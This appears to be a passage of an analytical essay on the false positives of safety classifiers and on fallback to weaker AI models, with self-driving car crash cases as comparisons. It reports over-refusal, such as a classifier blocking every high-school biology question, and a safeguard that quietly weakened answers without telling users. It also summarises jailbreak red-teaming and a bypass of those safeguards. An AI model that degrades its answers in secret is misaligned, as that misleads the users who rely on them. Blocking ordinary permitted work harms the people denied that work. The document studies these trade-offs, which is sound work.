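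An operator that bears only a tenth of the harm will treat a harm equal to 500 wrong blocks as if it were equal to 50, so it will prefer the loose cutoff and let through 200 harmful requests instead of 100. Commercial pressure could therefore weaken a classifier without anyone switching it off or ignoring an alarm.

More mistakes are acceptable in a system that only flags conversations for review than in one that blocks them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that prompts Claude to assess each conversation just after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor would raise about 128 false flags for each correct one.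 But a false flag doesn't interrupt the user, and the monitor gives each conversation a priority score so that reviewers can start with the worst.

### How much classifiers have improved

Anthropic's best-documented attempt to block fewer harmless requests is its *Constitutional Classifiers*. These are AI models trained on examples generated from a "constitution", Anthropic's term for a written list of what to allow and what to block. Anthropic built them mainly to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions on a dangerous subject.

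Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to break a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, but the prototype was much too strict for ordinary use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic and let fewer of the recorded attacks succeed. A third version, covering only chemical weapons, needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

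The comparison between the first two versions is good evidence that a better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without giving up protection. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the attackers designed their prompts to beat the first version and had no chance to adapt them to the second.

The current design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), checks requests in two stages. The first stage is a detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block. Because a first-stage flag doesn't cause a refusal, the first stage can flag requests more readily without annoying users. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests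 for refusal, or one in 2,000. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, including any correct ones.

The latest improvement is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found that a system of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and that two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The final system improves more clearly on computing power, needing only 3.5% as much as the older design.

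The new system may also be harder to break, but the evidence is thin. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would still have found at most one serious vulnerability about 12% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrong blocks, including a rise of at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations, and then chose the cutoff that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This works like an error budget for wrong blocks. The method is practical when nobody can put a number on the harm, but the cutoff stays the same if the harm turns out to be ten times worse, whereas the threshold formula would lower it almost tenfold.

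### Fable 5 and its safety margin

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead chose strong protection and accepted that many more harmless requests would be blocked. The company thought the model could seriously help people plan cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier triggers, a weaker model answers the request.

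Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. A wide margin catches harmful requests that look fairly innocent. It also makes small jailbreaks less useful, since someone who slightly misleads the classifier may get answers only to requests that were harmless anyway.

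When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate for a particular user could be very different. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an early independent test, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered all 120.

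In the same test, the classifier blocked 11 of 15 virology questions, a lower share than for high-school biology. With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that the classifier blocked questions mostly for their subject rather than their danger. Anthropic had intended something close to this, since it launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

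*What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that counting sessions also understates how intrusive the safeguards are for long tasks. An agent may give the classifier hundreds of chances to make a mistake, compared with one for a person asking a single question. If each step has a 0.1% chance of triggering a wrong block, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of at least one.

Complaints began immediately. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Most of the anger was about the hidden safeguard mentioned earlier, which weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but made it visible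 within days.

Anthropic's wish to launch quickly affected the safeguard's design. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. Hiding the safeguard from users let Anthropic launch sooner and keep false positives low, but the company later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

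### Stricter for code, then looser for biology

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch because of the export-control order. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Before the model returned in July, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

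Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional tasks, reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging from production data, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The model's score on a benchmark of other professional work hardly changed. The pattern fits Anthropic's description, although a comparison of scores can't rule out some other change to the service.

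By Anthropic's account, this tightening prevented little harm. The company tested older and less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It described the behavior as routine defensive work within the safety margin. If that is right, *L* was small for these requests and the threshold formula would have let most of them through. The new classifier probably made commercial sense anyway, because Anthropic could not sell the model while it was withdrawn. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to block more requests if a government can keep its product off the market.

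Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that an update had reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

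Anthropic defends the broad blocking at launch by arguing that building a precise classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". With the crude classifier, people working on law or mathematics could use the model for about forty days before the August update, not counting the withdrawal.

This argument is reasonable if the broad classifier was as protective as the precise one would have been. It also complicates the claim that commercial pressure weakens safeguards, because the wish to sell the model sooner led Anthropic to block more requests. But the comparison omits the harmful requests that any classifier will miss, which an unreleased model can't answer. The early release added forty days of that risk along with forty days of useful work, and Anthropic has published no estimate of either.

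### What happens when people approve every action

Requiring human approval also blocks actions until someone judges them safe. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, so most prompts interrupted users unnecessarily.

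Frequent unnecessary prompts also cause alert fatigue. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code, but that is a weaker explanation for the decline within a session. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

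The automated check that replaces these prompts blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The check's fast first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, but a slower second stage cleared most of those.

That improvement came with more missed dangerous actions. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the second stage avoids about 780 wrong blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous action does less damage than 780 wrong blocks.

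A wrong block here does little damage, because the agent normally tries another approach and loses only one attempt. This makes 780 wrong blocks easier to accept than if each one ended the task. It also suggests that operators can have strict safeguards without frustrating users by making blocks less disruptive. Halving the disruption from each wrong block has almost the same effect on the threshold as doubling the harm, which justifies blocking more.

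### Better classifiers or commercial pressure

News coverage described the August biology update as a loosening (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), while Anthropic's own title called it an improvement. Both descriptions could be right, because an 85% reduction in blocks can happen in several ways.

Suppose the launch classifier blocked 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful. A better classifier might block 15,000, including all 100 harmful ones. The old classifier with a looser cutoff might also block 15,000, but include only 70 of the harmful ones. In both cases, the company could truthfully announce an 85% reduction in blocked requests. A company could also achieve much of the reduction by changing its rules so that high-school biology is no longer a reason to block, which requires neither a more accurate classifier nor a greater willingness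 to miss the harms that matter.

Anthropic's account mostly supports a combination of narrower rules and a better classifier. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. If Anthropic had only wanted fewer complaints, it could have moved the cutoff in minutes. But it said only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. It gave no miss rate for either version, so the new one may miss more than the old one did.

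The most useful evidence would be the share of harmful requests that each version misses, measured on the same requests, including jailbreak attempts that were in neither version's training data. If the newer version blocks far fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful requests, it is a better classifier, whatever the company's motive for building it. Outsiders could repeat the 120-question test to measure how often each version blocks harmless requests, but they can't easily test for misses without asking a model for dangerous information. Government testers are in a better position to do so, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the July change.

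A company's internal records could show whether commercial pressure influenced the cutoff. If staff set an acceptable miss rate before they looked at complaints or lost sales, and then kept to it, the pressure probably affected only how quickly they worked. If they raised that rate after a bad month, the pressure affected safety. Comparing subjects would also help, because if revenue drove the loosening, the cutoff would have loosened most where blocked customers spend the most, even if the classifier had improved more elsewhere.

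Public information about Anthropic's incentives doesn't settle the matter. Goldman noted that the company launched Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the later public filing and concluded that Anthropic was playing down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. One commentator's reading of a document written to attract shareholders is weak evidence of how engineers set a cutoff. The wide margin at launch is some evidence on the other side, since Anthropic chose it despite expecting it to frustrate users.

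Commercial pressure probably explains why Anthropic worked on false positives so soon after launch, but there is no good public evidence that this pressure made the biology classifier miss more harmful requests. Anthropic has published a miss rate before, 17% for the automated check in Claude Code, but publishing one for biological weapons might encourage attackers.

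## Switching to a weaker model instead of refusing

Mistakenly blocking a request disrupts the user much less if another model answers it. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker Claude model can answer instead, so the conversation continues. Reliability engineers use a similar technique, *graceful degradation*, to keep overloaded services running.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a cluster of servers that has been handling 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,200 when another cluster fails. If the servers try to answer them all, they may crash and push the load onto other clusters, which may then crash too. The operator can *shed load* by returning an error to the extra 200 requests, or serve simpler answers. A search engine might search only the data it holds in memory, or rank results with a faster, less accurate method. If a simpler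 answer takes half the work, giving one to 400 of the 1,200 requests reduces the load to the equivalent of 1,000 full answers, and nobody gets an error. According to Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation*, Google Search favors higher-ranked pages under high load and recomputes the results when the load falls.

Google advises engineers to keep degraded modes rare, to set an alert for when too many servers enter one, and to have a quick way to turn it off. It also recommends using the mode regularly, because code that never runs is often broken. This advice suits AI services too. But Google simplifies search results because its servers can't keep up, whereas an AI developer that switches models could give the better answer and chooses not to.

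### What happens after a block

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained the mechanism to developers on the day the model launched. Suppose the retailer's assistant runs on Fable 5, and a customer pastes in a suspicious email containing malicious code and asks whether the email is genuine.

1. The classifier blocks the request. Without fallback, Anthropic's server would return the success code, 200, and give "refusal" as the reason the model stopped.
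2. If the retailer has turned on fallback for that request, the server instead sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 and returns that model's answer.
3. If part of Fable 5's answer has already appeared on the customer's screen, the text stays there and Opus 4.8 continues from it.
4. Later questions in the conversation go straight to Opus 4.8, because the email is still in the history and would probably trigger the classifier again.
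5. If several agents are sharing the work, only the agent that received the refusal switches. The others stay on Fable 5.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, adds some limits. The server keeps a record of the switch for about an hour, but developers can't rely on this. If the answer isn't being streamed as the model writes it, the server discards Fable 5's partial text and the weaker model starts again. Only a classifier block triggers a fallback, so if Fable 5 is overloaded, the customer gets an error, unlike with the gateways that switch providers after a fault.

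Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use the API have to request it each time they call the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a switch.

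### Who pays for a block

A model has to process the whole conversation before it can reply. The server can keep the processed text in a *cache* to avoid repeating that work, but each model needs its own cache, so switching models normally requires paying to process the conversation again. Storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, or twice the normal price to keep it for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. After a fallback to Opus 4.8, Anthropic charges the reading rate, even though that model has nothing stored.

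Suppose the conversation is 100,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text) and Opus 4.8's normal input price is $5 per million tokens. Storing the conversation would cost 62.5 cents, and reading the stored copy would cost 5 cents. At launch, Anthropic also did not charge for the input to Fable 5 if the block came before any output. The customer would therefore have paid 5 cents plus the price of Opus 4.8's answer, about the same as if the conversation had used Opus 4.8 from the start. Developers who write their own retry have to claim the discount within five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

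Free refusals also help attackers, who can try thousands of prompts against a classifier without paying for the failures. Anthropic now charges for blocks on biology, building advanced AI models, and extracting the model's internal reasoning, even when the model has produced no output. It chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it had measured few false positives in them. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the classifier pays for the refusal as well as the weaker answer. Blocks for cybersecurity, where Anthropic still warns users to expect high fallback rates, remain free if they come before any output.

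### Blocking more and refusing less

The earlier rule for blocking a request, *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*), weighs the cost of a wrong refusal (*c*) against the loss from a harmful answer (*L*). Fallback adds a third choice. Let *d* be the cost of giving a harmless user a weaker answer, and *W* the loss if the weaker model answers a harmful request. Then:

- switching is better than using the strong model when *p* × (*L* − *W*) > (1 − *p*) × *d*
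- refusing is better than switching when *p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × (*c* − *d*)

Suppose a refusal costs a harmless user $1 and a weaker answer costs 10 cents. A harmful answer does $1,000 of damage if it comes from the strong model and $100 if it comes from the weaker one. The best choices are then:

| Chance that the request is harmful | Without fallback | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Strong model answers | Strong model answers |
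| 0.01% to 0.1% | Strong model answers | Weaker model answers |
| 0.1% to 0.9% | Refuse | Weaker model answers |
| Above 0.9% | Refuse | Refuse |

Being able to switch models makes the developer stricter in the second row and more lenient in the third. The net effect on safety depends on how many harmful requests fall into each row and how much less dangerous the weaker model is. If the weaker model's help caused $950 of damage instead of $100, the best choice would always be to answer with the stronger model or refuse.

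A fallback model has to be weaker in the subject that makes the request dangerous. Anthropic chooses the model by subject, so Fable 5 now falls back to Claude Opus 5 for biology and to the older Opus 4.8 for hacking. Finding a suitable model gets harder as the weaker ones improve. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has become capable enough in biology to need classifiers similar to Fable 5's, and it falls back to Opus 5. When someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning, Anthropic blocks the request instead of sending it to a fallback model.

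Being able to fall back to Opus 4.8 probably encouraged Anthropic to block requests broadly at Fable 5's launch, since Bricken and colleagues presented the fallback as part of the plan for releasing the model sooner. Without it, Anthropic might have blocked fewer requests or delayed the launch.

### Weaker answers without notice

At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that weakened its answers about building advanced AI models without notifying users. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. Goldman reported that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who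 used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the policy would also weaken help for people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic apologized the next day. In a statement that Willison quoted, it said that starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It also said the API would return a reason for each refusal, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

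Silent degradation has a security advantage because attackers can't easily tell which of their prompts triggered the safeguard. But honest users can't tell either, so an engineer who gets a poor design for a training system may blame the model or build the flawed system. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 weakened answers a day if there were 10 million daily requests. Anyone who received one by mistake would have no reason to report it, so Anthropic's expectation of very few false positives would have been hard to check.

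Switching to a weaker model without telling the user is much like version B of the refund code, in which the program hides a failure and continues. If the system discloses the switch, people can reject the answer, change the request or end the task.

Software can still fail to detect a switch, even though Anthropic intends switches to be visible. In the June version of the API, if the block came before any output, a streamed answer began with Opus 4.8's text, and a program had to check the model name in the response to detect the switch. The current version marks the switch at the start of the answer, but later turns that go straight to the weaker model have no marker, so developers have to check the usage record. The retailer's customers learn of the switch only if the retailer chooses to show it.

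### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also began by rerouting some users without a clear notice. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), an automated monitor could route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The monitor's first stage picked out cybersecurity-related traffic, and the second judged how dangerous it was. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the second stage caught 77.8% of those it should have flagged, but 62.9% of its flags were wrong. That share could be quite different on ordinary traffic, but OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

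A week after the release, a user posted a log in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026) showing that the older GPT-5.2 was answering instead. The user had investigated because the model had become slower and felt different. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes what appears to be a company statement about plans to add notices about rerouting. Daniel Vaughan's developer guide, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), reports that the notices existed by April. By then, repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model.

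OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users choose whether to switch to a weaker model. When a request looks risky, OpenAI delays the answer while it runs another check. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. If the check finds the answer unsafe, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

OpenAI treats businesses that use its API more harshly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may suspend access to its strongest cybersecurity models after suspicious activity, and requests then return an error. If a business hasn't given each of its users an identifier, one user's behavior can get the whole organization cut off. These customers have a strong reason to write code that handles refusals, which ordinary error monitoring will detect. They also have more reason to complain about false positives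 than Anthropic's customers, who can get an answer from another model.

### Products that never expect a refusal

Anthropic advises developers to set up fallback to another model "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user". It warns elsewhere that omitting fallback from a request "loses the protection on exactly the requests most likely to need it", meaning the product's protection against refusals.

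A product built this way will still meet a refusal occasionally, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and can be overloaded. Suppose the retailer handles 100,000 requests a day, the classifier blocks 0.1% of them, and Opus 4.8 is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Even if Opus 4.8 never refuses anything itself, the retailer will see one refusal every ten days on average. Developers could easily forget to handle something so rare, and the assistant may then show a blank answer or keep sending the same request to the model that refused it. Google's advice about degraded modes applies here to refusals instead, since they are now the path that rarely runs. The retailer could test how its product handles them by returning artificial refusals in a small share of test conversations.

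Anthropic points out that monitoring based on error rates never registers refusals, so a customer might not notice even if a faulty classifier blocked every request for a day. It recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for when the gap between them grows.

Refusals can mislead safety testers as well. By default, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, treats a refusal as "just another model output", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. A refused task typically scores zero, like a failed one. If a model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks and fails 20, and the other 30 are refused, it scores 50%, although it solved 71% of the tasks it was allowed to attempt. Testers can turn on a setting that reports each refusal as an error, but used alone, it ends the whole test at the first refusal.

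Fallback may make it easier to stop the strong model altogether. A company whose product already works with Opus 4.8 has less to lose if Anthropic withdraws Fable 5, as it did in June. The company's developers could switch by naming Opus 4.8 in their requests. They would have to do this themselves, because the automatic switch responds only to classifier blocks.

Switching to a weaker model is much less useful when the task needs to stop. If a classifier blocks the retailer's refund agent and Opus 4.8 takes over, the agent still has its key to the payment system and its list of pending refunds. Anthropic tells developers to discard any action Fable 5 had started to request through the retailer's own tools before the block, but Opus 4.8 can request the same refund again. A weaker model limits harm that depends on knowledge or skill, and issuing a wrong refund requires little of either. Developers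 set fallback separately for each request, so the retailer can allow it for delivery questions and leave it off for refunds. A blocked refund then waits until a member of staff has checked it.

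## Vehicles and machines whose unnecessary stops were suppressed

Engineers and workers have good reasons to suppress needless stops in physical machines. The retailer can leave a blocked refund until morning, but a car that brakes hard for an imaginary hazard may cause a crash behind it, and a factory press that halts every few minutes produces very little. However, engineers and workers sometimes suppress necessary stops too.

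### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

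| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 44.7 | Switched its classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Recognized an emergency and began to suppress braking |
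| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | 39.0 | Hit the woman |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever preventing a crash would require braking harder than about 0.7 g or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During the delay, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert them when the delay began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

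Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme maneuvers for no reason. That was a legitimate safety concern. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking may not have caused those collisions, but more of it would probably have led to more of them. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected more to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

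Removing only the delay would have helped little. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 meters from the woman when the suppression began. If it had started braking at once under its original limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because those limits let the braking force build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph.

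The car's poor perception mattered more. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also didn't count crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian. In Uber's simulation, software from six months later detected her 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked and avoided the crash.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, but for a different reason. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and there was no rule for which system's braking commands took priority. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash,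 Uber resolved these conflicts by changing its radar frequency and agreeing on a priority rule with Volvo.

With both kinds of automatic braking suppressed or switched off, the operator was the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. That reduction is the clearest evidence in the case that pressure to expand weakened a safeguard. The delay is weaker evidence of pressure for uptime, because Uber had stopped carrying passengers in these cars in November 2017.

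Uber later shortened the suppression in steps and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. By then the cars had better software and were driving at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. The result shows that engineers can sometimes remove a suppression once the system produces fewer false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the suppression was unnecessary in March 2018.

### A Cruise car that stopped and then moved

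On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Fortune (2024) reported that it stopped but misclassified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet. The taxi started moving again so soon after stopping that Cruise's remote staff had no time to assess the scene. The woman survived with severe injuries.

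Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors explain why the car didn't recognize that moving was dangerous.

In November, Cruise recalled the software, which ran on 950 vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's description of the defect: after some collisions, the car could "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2.

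Pressure not to block traffic may have contributed to this design. Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about stranded Cruise cars had accumulated almost from the start of its San Francisco service in summer 2022, and that people had accused the cars of interfering with emergency vehicles. These complaints gave Cruise a reason to clear the lane after a minor crash. But they are circumstantial evidence at best, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is also dangerous, and engineers might have chosen the same response without them.

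Cruise also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct, including its dealings with regulators. The review is a poor source on any commercial pressure from GM, Cruise's parent company. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe GM's.

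Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, but it could drag someone who is under the car. If blocking a lane costs $1,000 and dragging a person does $10 million of harm, the threshold formula for blocking requests implies that the car should stay still whenever there is more than about a one in 10,000 chance that someone is underneath. A short wait for a remote assistant would also have cost very little.

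Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped, but not that it had then dragged the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of this omission, according to Cruise.

### Stopped cars in a blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had the opposite problem two years later. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

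Each stop was a precaution, but these cars were not safe while stationary. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent a surge of confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

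A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send five. If a blackout raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. Each car is following a sensible rule, but the rule works only if the cars don't all need help at the same time. AI agents that pause for human approval could create the same kind of queue if one fault affected thousands of them at once.

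Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Stopping the cars this way was more useful than leaving them where they had halted, but it required working cars and clear streets.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now adjusting them for a larger fleet. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At a hearing in March 2026, it also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many remote staff it has per car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo solved the problem by making better decisions, hiring more people or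 accepting more risk.

Robotaxis have since blocked San Francisco's streets for other reasons. Some Waymo cars ran out of charge in gridlock over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and the company temporarily paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

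### Features that kept cars moving

A Waymo feature meant to prevent obstruction has also made cars drive on when the law required them to stay stopped. Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The software then classed some cars that had stopped for a bus as obstructing it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing.

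The Waymo case is stronger evidence than the Cruise case because Waymo identified a rule against blocking traffic as the reason its cars moved. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. But the rule existed to help buses and other priority vehicles, so the case is evidence about pressure to keep traffic moving rather than about revenue.

By November 17, 2025, Waymo had installed a fix that kept the cars from giving priority to moving out of the way in all 3,067 affected vehicles. The fix may not have been enough. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining it in November 2026, and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Another fault might explain some of those incidents.

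Waymo cars have also failed to stop for other hazards. In April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. That same day, Waymo restricted driving where such floods were likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This incident and the cars stuck on flooded streets in November show that making a car generally more or less willing to stop is a poor remedy, because the car has to judge whether it can cross the water.

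On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to a failure to recognize the construction zone, too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that swerves into a work zone to avoid another danger trades a risk to one group of people for a risk to another.

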